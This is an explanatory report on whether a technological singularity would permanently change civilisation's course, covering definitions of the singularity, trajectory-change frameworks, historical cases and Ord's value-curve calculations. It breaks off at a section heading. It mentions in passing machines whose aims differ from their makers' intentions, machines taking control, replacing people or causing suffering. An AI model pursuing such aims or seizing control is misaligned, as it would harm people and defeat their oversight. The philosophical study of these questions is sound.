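# Would a technological singularity permanently change the course of civilisation?

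## What a technological singularity is

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines take over the work of invention and technology advances far faster than it could through human work alone. Such a period would matter a great deal on almost any account, but how it would matter is less clear. It might lead civilisation to a future it would otherwise never have reached, perhaps under rulers or values that nobody could later remove, or it might only bring about the same inventions and the same eventual future a few centuries early.

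*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the essay that brought the word into wide use, contains both ideas. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, expected developments that people had thought a million years off, if they came at all, to arrive within the next century. He also made a claim about the outcome, comparing the coming change to an avalanche. He thought people could not prevent it, but because they would set it off, they had some freedom over the initial conditions, even if nobody could be sure which nudge was the right one.

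### Where the word comes from

In mathematics and physics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or the equations stop giving an answer. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to human history in 1958, in a tribute to his colleague John von Neumann. Ulam recalled a conversation about ever faster technological progress, which seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Vinge, who quotes the passage, thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge first used the word in a 1983 opinion article, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a much larger audience with a 2005 book.

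The idea of machines that improve machines is older than this use of the word. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, begins the history of the idea of rapid machine takeover with Alan Turing, who expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control. Eight years later, the statistician I. J. Good wrote of an "explosion". Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, argued that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one and would then hand all the problems of science over to machines. He thought this could lead to Utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

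### Three meanings

The best-known meaning of the term is the *intelligence explosion*, which Good (1965) described in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good called a machine ultraintelligent if it could far surpass the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. Its successor could do the same again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often omit this condition. For example, the quotation in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), the paper that did most to introduce the subject to academic philosophers, stops just before it.

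Chalmers restates the argument in three steps. By "AI" he means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, by "AI+" one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and by "AI++" one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI within centuries, that if there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades. Each step assumes that nothing, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban, stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to build other intelligent systems. The argument also assumes that intelligence is one thing that an observer could measure and compare across very different systems, which Chalmers grants a critic might question.

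Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) set a much higher threshold than surpassing the cleverest human. They say the intelligence explosion ends in systems that far surpass "biological humanity as a whole".

Good's reasoning leads to a sequence of ever better machines, but the total improvement could be small. If each generation improves on the last by half as much as the one before (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), every machine is better than its designer, yet the series levels off about 21 per cent above its starting point. For an explosion to occur, the gains must not dwindle as they accumulate, and the time between generations must not lengthen. Most of the dispute over the intelligence explosion is about whether these conditions would be met.

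Vinge's essay uses the term in another sense, for a *horizon* beyond which prediction fails, a point "where our models must be discarded". He thought science fiction writers had felt this first. They could once set galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations soon ran into "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge expected prediction to fail because minds greater than human would be driving events. He thought such minds could come from artificial intelligence, networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a window that has not yet closed. The horizon is a claim about the limits of human foresight and does not specify a mechanism or a rate of growth.

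The remaining meaning is the mathematical one, *growth to infinity in finite time*. Suppose a quantity x, such as processing speed or economic output, grows in proportion to its own size (dx/dt = kx). Growth is then exponential, so each doubling takes as long as the last and x is finite at every date. If x instead grows in proportion to the square of its size (dx/dt = kx²), growth is hyperbolic, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. With a starting value of x₀, the solution is x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t), which goes to infinity at t = 1/(kx₀).

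Ray Solomonoff found a mechanism of this sort for computers in 1985. Chalmers calls it the "speed explosion" and quotes a short 1996 version by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and that the designers are programs running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, by which time the speed has passed every finite bound.

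Nobody expects a real quantity to become infinite. Chalmers says that the laws of physics forbid it, although he thinks human brains are probably nowhere near the physical limits, which leaves room for a very steep rise before growth has to stop. The philosopher David Thorstad is much more doubtful. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he singles out a model by Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. He compares it with a 1960 calculation that extended the growth of world population and arrived at an infinite number of people by 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion. An infinity in such a model is best read as a sign that the equation will stop applying at some earlier date, which the equation can't be used to predict.

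None of these claims implies the others. An intelligence explosion could stop at physical limits without anything becoming infinite. Some of its effects might also be predictable, just as a beginner at chess can predict that a grandmaster will win without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves. Chalmers, for example, lists possible consequences, including cures for all known diseases and an arms race between machines.

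Prediction can also fail without superhuman machines. Someone in 1700 could not have predicted the present, and von Neumann's remark seems to have been about ordinary change of that kind. In the 1960 population model, growth went to infinity without anyone becoming more intelligent. A speed explosion need not involve greater intelligence either, since the machines might only do the same thinking faster. Vinge doubted that speed alone would achieve much, and asked whether a dog's mind, run fast enough to live a thousand years, would reach any human insight. Nor does hyperbolic growth prevent forecasting, since anyone who trusts the formula can calculate the value at every moment before the curve reaches infinity.

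### A singularity-style transition

The question about destination and date doesn't depend on any of these strong claims. It requires only a *singularity-style transition*, meaning a period of years or decades in which AI-driven research brings about technological change that would otherwise take far longer. Growth may stay finite throughout, and the transition need not happen on a particular day. The machines need not be incomprehensibly clever, as long as they are good enough at research and there are enough of them. An intelligence explosion would produce such a transition, but a very large workforce of artificial researchers, each no better than a good human one, might also do so.

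The standard illustration of a technological singularity is a century of research done in ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could bring this about. In a companion post of the same title, Forethought, the research group that published the paper, asks readers to imagine everything that science and technology would produce by 2125 at the last century's pace arriving within a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect very rapid progress even if recursive self-improvement, the loop central to Good's argument, never starts and the computing power behind AI soon stops growing, provided that AI can meaningfully stand in for human researchers.

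Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States bombed Hiroshima six years and eight months later, in August 1945. At ten times the speed, that interval would shrink to eight months. Governments then took until 1968 to open the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature. At the faster pace, they would have had a little over two years to reach the same point. Yet much of life would not speed up. A country with five-year parliamentary terms would still hold only two general elections in a decade, and a child born at the start of that decade would be ten at the end.

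The weaker notion of a singularity faces different objections from the strong one. Thorstad argues against the hypothesis that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow, that its growth will accelerate and stay fast through many orders of magnitude, and that this will end in a fundamental break in human history. He separates this hypothesis from weaker economic claims, which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration. Someone could accept all his objections to the strong hypothesis and still think that a century's research might fit into a decade or two. Objections to the weaker claim are more specific, and concern questions such as how fast research gets harder as it advances and how much of it has to wait for physical experiments.

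### Three terms

In this report, *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. According to *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023), the term goes back to a 1997 article on military technologies by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that could replace human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. METR's *AGI: Definitions and Potential Impacts* gives the common definition today as human-level performance on the vast majority of cognitive tasks. This report's definition is stricter and includes cost, which matters a good deal to the pace of research. Machines that matched a good chemist but cost a thousand times as much would be too expensive to do a century's worth of chemistry in ten years.

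*Technological maturity* is the point at which civilisation has invented essentially every important technology. If such a point exists and civilisation would have reached it anyway, getting there faster means having the same technologies sooner. Those technologies don't by themselves determine where civilisation ends up, since two civilisations could use them for very different purposes.

An *existential catastrophe* is either the extinction of humanity or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. One example is a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, even if everyone survived. A war that killed billions would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt and civilisation went on roughly as it would have without the war.

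### Why anyone thinks in millions of years

Whether a change is permanent matters mainly to those who care about the very distant future. Some philosophers do, mostly because of how many people could live then. They hold that a life matters as much in the far future as it does now. If civilisation survives, nearly all the people who will ever live have yet to be born, and the total becomes vastly larger if people settle other stars. The Financial Times reported Bostrom's version of the argument, on which averting future catastrophes would help far more people than curing cancer or ending extreme poverty today. *Longtermism* is the view that influencing the long-term future for the better is a key moral priority. AI is relevant because it might make very long-lasting effects possible in practice. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that institutions built on AGI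 could pursue a fixed set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

Many philosophers are unpersuaded. Some think that people owe more to those already alive than to those who may never exist, or that failing to bring happy people into existence wrongs nobody. Others accept the moral argument but doubt that anyone can foresee the effects of an action even a few centuries out, in which case the enormous numbers don't help us decide what to do. Thorstad quotes a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence that regretted the tendency "to dwell on radical long-term outcomes" of AI research, and he suggests concentrating on problems with better evidence behind them, such as biased systems and distorted labour markets. He adds that belief in the singularity has helped to move charitable money away from global health and towards preventing existential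 catastrophe.

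## What counts as a trajectory change

A *trajectory change* is a lasting change to the course civilisation would otherwise have taken. Beckstead (2013) introduced the term in his philosophy dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. The world's *trajectory*, in his sense, is a rough summary of how the future will unfold in the respects that matter on a large scale, such as how rich and happy people are, which technologies they have and how well things are going overall. He suggests picturing a set of graphs, each plotting one of these quantities over time.

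Beckstead sorts the benefits of doing good into three kinds. *Proximate benefits* are fairly predictable and come soon, and they are the ones people usually have in mind. For example, a child has a better life after a surgeon cures their blindness. The cure may also contribute to *faster development*. The child may grow up to be more productive, so the country's economy may grow very slightly faster and some inventions may arrive a little sooner. *Trajectory changes* alter where the world is heading. Beckstead's extreme example is preventing an existential catastrophe, and a much smaller one is the loss of a dolphin species that people loved. He also thinks teaching the next generation slightly better moral values might improve the whole future by some fraction, and he regards even a one-millionth improvement, in expectation, as large enough for his argument.

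Whether faster development counts as a trajectory change depends on how we define a trajectory. If a trajectory is a set of graphs plotted against time, then anything that speeds up development changes it by making the curves steeper. Beckstead instead describes faster development as moving along the same trajectory more quickly, so a change in speed alone would not count. Ord raises the same issue in a footnote to *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. Someone who models civilisation as a path through a space of possible states has to decide whether the same path at a different speed is a different trajectory. The choice matters here because people generally agree that a singularity would speed up development. If speed alone made a new trajectory, a singularity would be a trajectory change by definition, and calling it one would tell us nothing about where civilisation ends up.

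*Trajectory change*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia, defines the term as "a persistent change to total value at every point in the long-term future" and treats faster development as a separate aim. But if a civilisation kept improving forever, a ten-year head start would leave it better off at every later date. The definition excludes a head start only if progress eventually levels off, as it might at technological maturity.

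### Narrower and wider uses

William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) uses the term more narrowly. A review in City Journal explains the book's scheme by describing human existence over time as a line on a graph. Securing humanity's survival makes the line longer, while changing humanity's trajectory improves the future it gets if it survives. The book therefore puts its chapters on moral change and the lock-in of values under trajectory changes, and those on extinction, collapse and stagnation under a separate heading. In this sense, a singularity that left everybody under permanent rulers would be a trajectory change, but one that killed everyone would not.

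*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) draws the line in a slightly different place and gives a formula for it. Let P be the probability that civilisation avoids an existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if it does, with a future after such a catastrophe as the zero point. The subscript x stands for taking some action and b for a baseline in which one wastes one's time or money. The difference the action makes is then

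(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b).

The article calls the part before the plus sign the action's *existential impact* and the part after it the action's *trajectory impact*. In one of its examples, setting up a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also make the future 5 per cent less valuable at all times. If the future is worth 100 without the government, the existential impact is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5, so the government makes things worse by 4 overall. MacAskill's book would call a permanent tyranny a trajectory change, whereas the article counts a global totalitarian regime that never ends as an existential catastrophe.

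In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) classify possible futures, not the effects of actions. One of their four types is a technological transformation, in which breakthroughs in nanotechnology, biotechnology or AI put civilisation on a "fundamentally different course". They connect such breakthroughs with the idea of a technological singularity. By contrast, on a *status quo trajectory*, present trends continue without major discontinuities and the world stays broadly recognisable to people alive now.

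On this use, a singularity counts as a change of course almost automatically. But Baum and colleagues admit that the boundary of the status quo is fuzzy, partly because some forecasts of transformative AI extrapolate a present trend, the steady improvement of computer hardware. They also conclude that a status quo trajectory is unlikely to continue into the distant future. The status quo is therefore a useful category for sorting futures but a poor baseline for judging what a singularity would change, since civilisation would probably have left that course anyway.

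Beckstead's broad use of "trajectory change" best suits the question about a singularity. A transition could change the future by causing extinction, permanent tyranny or slightly better values, and it would be odd to exclude the most drastic of these.

### Two senses of "change"

"Change" can mean a departure from the past trend or a departure from what would otherwise have happened. An adolescent growth spurt is a change in the first sense, because it sharply bends the graph of a child's height. It doesn't change how tall the child will end up, because it was already part of the child's expected growth. A long illness during those years might be a change in the second sense, leaving the child shorter than they would otherwise have been.

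A singularity-style transition would certainly be a change from the past. Whether it would also be a change from what would otherwise have happened depends on the alternative. If such a transition is coming anyway, it is already part of the world's trajectory, and its arrival changes nothing except perhaps the date. People can still change which transition occurs. They may be able to influence which country or company leads it, whether the machines have the aims their makers intended, and whether power ends up in a few hands or many. Vinge makes roughly this point when he compares the transition to an avalanche.

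Now suppose that people could avoid the transition. If every government banned advanced AI for as long as civilisation lasted, the future would be permanently different from one without the ban, so the transition itself would be a trajectory change. A fifty-year ban is harder to classify. It would only postpone the transition, but by then the leading countries might be different and people might know far more about controlling the machines, so the later transition could also be different.

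The comparison that matters for decisions is with what would otherwise have happened. Ord makes the same comparison when he measures the value of a change by the area between the original curve and the altered one. Nobody observes the course that history did not take, so evidence about it comes mostly from parallel cases, such as several peoples inventing the same thing independently, or similar societies ending up with different institutions.

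### Three tests

An event must pass three tests to count as an important trajectory change. *Persistence* is how long the difference lasts, which must be a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole future. *Contingency* means that the outcome could easily have been otherwise and would not have come about later anyway. *Significance* is how much better or worse the difference makes the world while it lasts.

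MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, turn these ideas into quantities. Take some feature of the world that lasts for a time T, given that a certain event occurs, and contributes a total value V. Let ΔT and ΔV be the differences the event makes to the duration and to the value. Then

- significance = ΔV/ΔT, the average value per unit of extra time;
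- persistence = T;
- contingency = ΔT/T, the share of the duration that is due to the event.

Multiplying persistence, contingency and significance gives ΔV, the value the event adds. In their example, a feature could contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value in four successive periods. Without the event, it would be present only in the middle two, for a total of 6. With the event, it is present in all four, for a total of 15. Persistence is 4, contingency is 2/4 and significance is 9/2. Their product is 9, the difference between 15 and 6.

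Because the three are multiplied, a very low score on one can cancel out high scores on the others. The definitions work best when an event makes a feature last longer. If the event improves the feature without making it last longer, ΔT is zero and the formula for significance doesn't work. For such cases, MacAskill and colleagues offer another version, in which significance is the feature's average value per unit of time and contingency is the share of its total value due to the event.

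Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) uses similar conditions, but adds that the effect on the value of the future should be predictable. That requirement is sensible for someone choosing what to work on, but an event can be a trajectory change without meeting it. Beckstead counts Paul's letters among past trajectory changes, and points out that nobody could have predicted the lasting effects of the life of Jesus.

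### How the historical cases do

Ord puts the lifespan of a typical species at about a million years. That is a modest figure for civilisation's future by the standards of this literature, but most of history is still brief by comparison.

The light bulb fails on contingency. Beckstead argues that if Thomas Edison had not invented it, someone else would have done so later. Joseph Swan was demonstrating a similar lamp in England at about the same time. If people use electric light for 10,000 years and Edison brought it forward by five, its contingency is 5/10,000, or 0.0005. Electric light may be important and long-lasting, but almost none of its value is due to Edison. Beckstead thinks the same is probably true of many inventions, including the printing press and the computer.

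The **QWERTY keyboard** has the opposite profile. Its designers could have put the letters in many other orders, but they chose one that suited early typewriters, and so many people learned it that switching became difficult. The layout has lasted about 150 years, but its significance is small. Economists disagree about whether the best-known rival layout is much faster, so the world may have lost very little by keeping QWERTY.

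The **US Constitution** is a more serious candidate, and Beckstead treats it as a real example. The group of men who wrote it could easily have written something different, and the amendment procedure makes it hard to alter. Its significance is large, although historians could reasonably dispute how different the country would have been under another constitution drafted by much the same people. The main doubt is about its persistence, since it has been in force only since 1789, about 0.02 per cent of a million years. But its effects could last much longer than the document itself. If American institutions decided how a transition to AGI went, and the result were permanent, then choices made in Philadelphia in 1787 would have helped shape the far future.

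**Caste in India** has lasted longer. A hymn in the Rig Veda, composed in the second millennium BC, describes the gods dividing a cosmic being's body to form the four main classes of society. Genetic evidence also shows that people have married within their own groups for thousands of years. The geneticist David Reich reports that groups living side by side in the same Indian village typically differ genetically two to three times as much as northern and southern Europeans do. The significance of caste is very great because it has kept enormous numbers of people in poverty and contempt.

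Whether the system in India was contingent is disputed. Speakers of related languages also conquered or settled Persia, Greece and Rome, and none of those societies developed anything comparable, which suggests that India could have turned out differently. But the system may have developed gradually, and something about ancient Indian politics may have made it hard to avoid. Three thousand years is an extraordinarily long time for a social institution to persist, but it is only 0.3 per cent of a million years.

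The agricultural revolution was one of the sharpest changes in human history, but probably not a very contingent one. Peoples in the Near East, China, Mexico and New Guinea took up farming independently. Baum and colleagues think that survivors of a catastrophe that destroyed agriculture would very likely develop it again, though they present their estimate as a hand-drawn sketch to stress how tentative it is. Even the significance of agriculture depends on what one values. On the standard Malthusian account, population grew until it had used up each gain in food production, so farming led to many more people without making the average person lastingly better off.

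The **industrial revolution** is much more disputed. Baum and colleagues point out that industry developed only once, in Britain, and then spread. China, India, Greece and Rome had advanced learning and large trading networks but never industrialised independently. Historians have attributed Britain's industrialisation to expensive labour and cheap energy and capital, to the Enlightenment and British institutions, or to all of these. Industry looks more like a historical coincidence if it required many conditions at once.

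However, a single case is weak evidence. As Baum and colleagues acknowledge, industry spread so fast that no other society had much time to develop it separately. How contingent it was also depends on the time span considered. If industry would otherwise have appeared 2,000 years later, and industrial civilisation lasts a million years, its contingency is only 0.002. If it would never have appeared, the figure is 1. People who disagree about whether the industrial revolution was a lucky accident or inevitable may therefore agree about everything that would have happened in the following century without it.

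None of the six cases clearly passes all three tests on a scale of a million years. The great economic revolutions do well on persistence and significance, but their contingency is low or uncertain. The Constitution and perhaps caste were more contingent, but they have lasted only a short time so far. The precedents therefore don't show that a singularity would be a trajectory change. Anyone who claims it would be has to explain why an arrangement could last after a singularity when earlier ones did not.

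MacAskill begins his explanation by comparing present society to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may later set hard. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critical post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, identifies three contentious claims behind this comparison: that society is plastic now, that people can shape its future values, and that history shows a pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity".

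### Trajectory change and path dependence

The keyboard is the textbook example of *path dependence*, a term from the social sciences. A feature is path dependent if it could easily have been different, results from something in the past, and is now hard or impossible to change. Beckstead quotes the political scientist Paul Pierson, who argued that politics is full of such features, and that small or chance events can have large consequences that are almost impossible to reverse.

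Path dependence and trajectory change both involve contingency, but most path dependence is too minor or short-lived to count as trajectory change. A path-dependent feature may be trivial, and it need only resist change for a while. Beckstead is interested in effects that last far longer than the usual examples of path dependence and could make a difference to the whole future.

A trajectory change can also occur when switching to another path would not be very difficult. A ruler with complete control over the world might be able to reform it but never want to. Forethought makes this point in explaining why "lock-in" is an awkward term, since it suggests a state that nobody could leave. The trajectory depends on whether things will in fact stay as they are, for whatever reason.

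### The argument in four premises

The case that a singularity would change civilisation's trajectory adds a claim about acceleration to the three tests:

1. **Acceleration.** AI may bring about a singularity-style transition.
2. **Persistence.** Such a transition would allow some arrangement of power, values or institutions to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's future.
3. **Contingency.** Which arrangement lasts depends on how the transition goes, and the same one would not come about later anyway.
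4. **Significance.** The possible arrangements differ greatly in value.

If all four are true, the way the transition goes may change the long-term future by a great deal, for better or worse.

Forethought's essay comes close to this argument. It assumes that AGI is at least reasonably likely within our lifetimes and that it would drive explosive technological development. Within years or decades, society would then develop many of the inventions that could make an arrangement last, such as institutions run by AGI and extremely long lives for rulers. Because these inventions would arrive so close together, the course of the future might change quite suddenly from wide open to fairly clear.

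The conclusion depends on each premise. If the acceleration premise is false and progress stays gradual, civilisation might still settle into one of several lasting arrangements. But it would do so over centuries and without a singularity, and many generations would be able to notice and correct mistakes.

If a change does not persist, its effects eventually disappear. For example, a regime might seize power during the transition, rule terribly for two hundred years and then collapse, and the world might gradually become what it would have been otherwise. This would be a catastrophe for everyone who lived under the regime, but civilisation's trajectory a million years later would be the same.

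Contingency would fail if competition or growing moral knowledge pushed every advanced civilisation towards the same arrangement. The transition would then be like the invention of farming, a major change that would have happened anyway. Without significance, the other premises could be true of a transition that permanently fixed something that hardly matters, such as which calendar people use.

The premises also have to be true together, in the same future. Rapid acceleration might make lasting arrangements less likely, for example if ten rival states acquired the new technologies at once and kept overturning one another's plans. To estimate the probability that all four premises are true, we therefore have to multiply together the probability of each premise given that the earlier ones are true. Someone who put each of these at ½ would get ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 6 per cent. So a person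 who finds every premise fairly plausible could still think the conclusion unlikely, though a longtermist could reply that 6 per cent is a lot when the whole future is at stake.

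## How the value of a changed trajectory is measured

To compare a permanent improvement with an early arrival, we need a common scale, and the philosopher Toby Ord offers one. He plots a single curve, v(t), which gives the value of humanity at each moment, with t in years from now. For someone who thinks that only happiness matters, the height of the curve is all the happiness in the world at that moment minus all the suffering. The curve stops at τ (the Greek letter tau), when humanity comes to an end. The value of the whole future, V, is the area under the curve, which equals its average height, v̄, multiplied by its length:

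V = ∫ v(t) dt (from 0 to τ) = v̄τ.

To value a change, we draw the curve again with the change in place and subtract the old area from the new one.

This works only if value is at least roughly a quantity that can be added up, and if each piece of value belongs to a particular time. Ord also gives value the same weight whenever it occurs. Many economists instead allow for *pure time preference*, which means caring less about a benefit simply because it comes later. Ord agrees that it makes sense to discount money, since people can invest it in the meantime and those who receive it later will probably be richer. But v(t) measures value itself, so those reasons don't apply. He adds that people in experiments are roughly indifferent to when somebody else receives a benefit, whatever they feel about the timing of their own.

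### Four ways to change the curve

Ord describes four simple changes, whose value depends on only a few features of the curve and not on its full shape.

- An **advancement** brings every later stage of the same trajectory forward by a fixed time, δt. The new curve is v(t + δt).
- A **speed-up** takes civilisation through all the later stages faster by a constant factor, s. The new curve is v(st). If s is 1.01, what would have taken 1,010 years takes 1,000. The lead keeps growing, whereas the lead from an advancement stays the same.
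- A **gain** raises the curve by a fixed amount, δv, at every moment. The new curve is v(t) + δv, and the change adds δv × τ. Saving a species might be a gain, if its existence is worth a certain amount each year.
- An **enhancement** makes every later moment better by a fixed proportion. The new curve is g × v(t), and the change adds (g − 1)v̄τ. Better moral values might have this effect if they guided everything civilisation did afterwards and would never have come about otherwise.

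The value of an advancement takes a little more work. Divide the area under the original curve into two pieces. A is the first δt years, and B is everything from then until τ. Let C be the δt years that would come next if humanity carried on past τ. The original future is worth A + B. After an advancement, civilisation skips A, goes through B early and has time for C before the end date arrives, so its future is worth B + C. The difference is C − A. If δt is short, each of these pieces is nearly a rectangle, so C is about v(τ)δt and A is about v(0)δt. This gives

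δV ≈ (v(τ) − v(0))δt.

In effect, civilisation swaps a short period at the present level for an equally short period at the final level. For a given final level, v(τ), B is the same whether the length of the future, τ, is a million years or a billion. A longer future might make v(τ) larger, but the extra years themselves add nothing to the value of arriving early.

### Fixed and movable end dates

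So far, the end date has been fixed. If it also comes δt years sooner, civilisation never gets C. Its future is then worth only B, so the advancement reduces the value of that future by A, or about v(0)δt. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album that gets better as it goes along. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but misses one good song.

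Speed-ups work similarly. If the end date is fixed, civilisation completes its original history early and spends the remaining (1 − 1/s)τ years at about the final level. A small speed-up therefore adds about (v(τ) − v̄)(1 − 1/s)τ. If the end comes earlier too, civilisation spends less time at every level and loses v̄(1 − 1/s)τ.

The date civilisation ends is fixed if the cause is external, such as the death of the Sun or an asteroid impact, but it can change if civilisation destroys itself by exhausting its resources, sinking into decadence or inventing a weapon it can't survive. Forethought's essay leaves open which is more likely, but points out that historians can show how much progress has improved people's lives without showing whether it has also brought the end closer.

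An advancement could still be good with a movable end date if skipping years also meant skipping some of their danger. This is plausible for asteroids, which strike at a certain rate per century, although the risk from such natural threats is very small. It is much less plausible for engineered diseases, because a civilisation that learns to make them in five years instead of fifty still has that ability and has had less time to prepare.

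### A worked example

Suppose the value of civilisation is 1 now, rises evenly to 10 over the next 1,000 years, and then stays at 10 until civilisation ends a million years from now. The average during the rise is 5.5, so the rise contributes 5.5 × 1,000 = 5,500. The plateau contributes 10 × 999,000 = 9,990,000, and the whole future is worth 9,995,500.

Suppose a singularity-style transition takes civilisation to the plateau at once. If the end date does not change, the future is worth 10 × 1,000,000 = 10,000,000, so the transition adds 4,500, or 0.045 per cent. If the end also comes 1,000 years earlier, the future is worth 9,990,000, so the transition reduces its value by 5,500.

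This imaginary transition is far more extreme than a century of progress in ten years. Compressing only the first century into a decade, with a fixed end date, would add about 770, or less than 0.01 per cent. A permanent 1 per cent speed-up would add only about 45, because there is nothing left to speed up once civilisation reaches the plateau. William MacAskill made this objection to speed-ups in an online discussion with Ord, arguing that value will at some point stop rising or reach a hard limit on its growth, so an apparent speed-up is really an advancement. Ord replied that it is still a speed-up, but one that matters only until the plateau.

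By contrast, a 1 per cent enhancement would add 99,955, about 22 times as much as skipping the entire rise. If civilisation instead lasted ten million years, the enhancement would add about a million, while skipping the rise would still add 4,500.

Reducing the risk of extinction has much the same effect as an enhancement. Suppose civilisation has an 80 per cent chance of surviving a danger in the near future, and its future is worth nothing if it doesn't. Raising the chance to 81 per cent raises the expected value of the future from 7,996,400 to 8,096,355, an increase of 1.25 per cent (81/80 = 1.0125).

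On this measure, a singularity that only brought the same future forward, even by a thousand years, would matter very little, while one that changed the later level would matter a great deal. If the transition led straight to a plateau of 9 instead of 10, the future would be worth 9,000,000, about 10 per cent less than with no transition. Even a plateau of 9.995 would be too low for the early arrival to make up for it. Anyone deciding whether to hurry should therefore care far more about the level the transition leads to than about its timing.

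The improvement also has to last. A 1 per cent improvement that disappeared after 10,000 years would add only 955, less than skipping the rise would add.

### Large changes and unknown curves

Ord derives his formulas for *marginal* changes, meaning small adjustments to the curve, and leaves large ones for later work. A singularity would be a large change. In the example, his formula for an advancement with a fixed end date gives 9 × 1,000 = 9,000, twice the true figure, because it treats value as constant at 1 during the skipped period, when it would have risen throughout. With a movable end date, the formula gives a loss of 1,000 instead of 5,500. We can correct these errors by calculating the areas directly, if we know the curve.

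A more serious difficulty is that a singularity would probably not shift the whole curve equally. A pure advancement moves every kind of progress forward together, including moral understanding and political institutions. AI might speed up chemistry tenfold without making elections more frequent or childhood shorter. Ord recognises that real attempts to speed up progress would be uneven in this way, and he thinks the unevenness could matter more than the advancement itself. Faster work on vaccines might reduce the risk of extinction, while faster work on weapons might increase it.

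In an online discussion with commenters about AI, Ord found it plausible that bringing AI forward would roughly bring everything forward, in addition to affecting existential risk. But he thought it would be easier to cut that risk by one in a million than to bring AI forward by a year without adding risk that outweighed the benefit of the extra year. In the example, a one-year advancement is worth about 9, slightly less than a millionth of the value of the whole future.

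Nobody knows what the real curve looks like, and some shapes would change the result. If value grew exponentially until the end, an advancement would act like an enhancement. At 2 per cent growth a year, being a year ahead would make every later moment 2 per cent better. Ord doubts that such growth could last long. Over 10,000 years, it would multiply value by about 10⁸⁶, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. MacAskill pointed out that even a tiny probability of such growth could dominate the calculation, because the totals would be so large. He disliked the argument. Ord didn't want to act on it either, but admitted that he had no principled reason for rejecting it.

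Expansion into space is a more realistic way for value to keep rising, but it doesn't make hurrying much more important. The universe's own expansion carries distant galaxies out of reach, and Ord estimates that setting out a year later would reduce the number of reachable stars by about one part in 5 billion. On that estimate, a thousand years' delay would reduce it by about one part in 5 million.

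A vast increase in wealth might not raise the curve much either. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner calculate how much risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept for faster growth. They prefer models in which the value of consumption approaches a ceiling. In one version, consuming C times the minimum needed to survive is worth 1 − 1/C. Ten times the minimum is then worth 0.9 and a thousand times is worth 0.999, so growth beyond the first tenfold increase adds little. If this is right, the height of the curve after a singularity would depend mainly on other things, such as how widely people shared the wealth and how they were treated.

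### Theories of value that don't fit

The framework allows for many views about what matters, since the height of the curve can include art, knowledge or equality as well as happiness, and a larger population can count for a great deal or for little. But Ord excludes views on which the value of one period depends on what happens in others. One such view is that the future should be judged by the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. If the population stayed the same size throughout the worked example, skipping the rise would raise this average from 9.9955 to 10, whether or not civilisation also ended 1,000 years earlier. The earlier end would therefore no longer turn the advancement into a loss.

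The measure also leaves out parts of morality that aren't about value, such as personal freedom and rules that nobody may break. A company that seized control of the world and then ruled it well might raise the curve, but that wouldn't show that it had a right to seize control.

A singularity raises the further problem of whose lives to count. MacAskill objected that "humanity" is vague, because it might or might not include uploaded human minds or AI systems with aims of their own. Ord replied that he meant it to include any worthy successors of our species. If machines replaced people but had worthwhile lives, the curve might continue at a high level. If the machines felt nothing, it would fall to zero, whatever they did. If they caused immense suffering, it would fall below zero. In that case, assigning zero value to the future after an existential catastrophe would badly understate the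 harm. Ord accepts this as a limitation of his model.

### Discounting and people now alive

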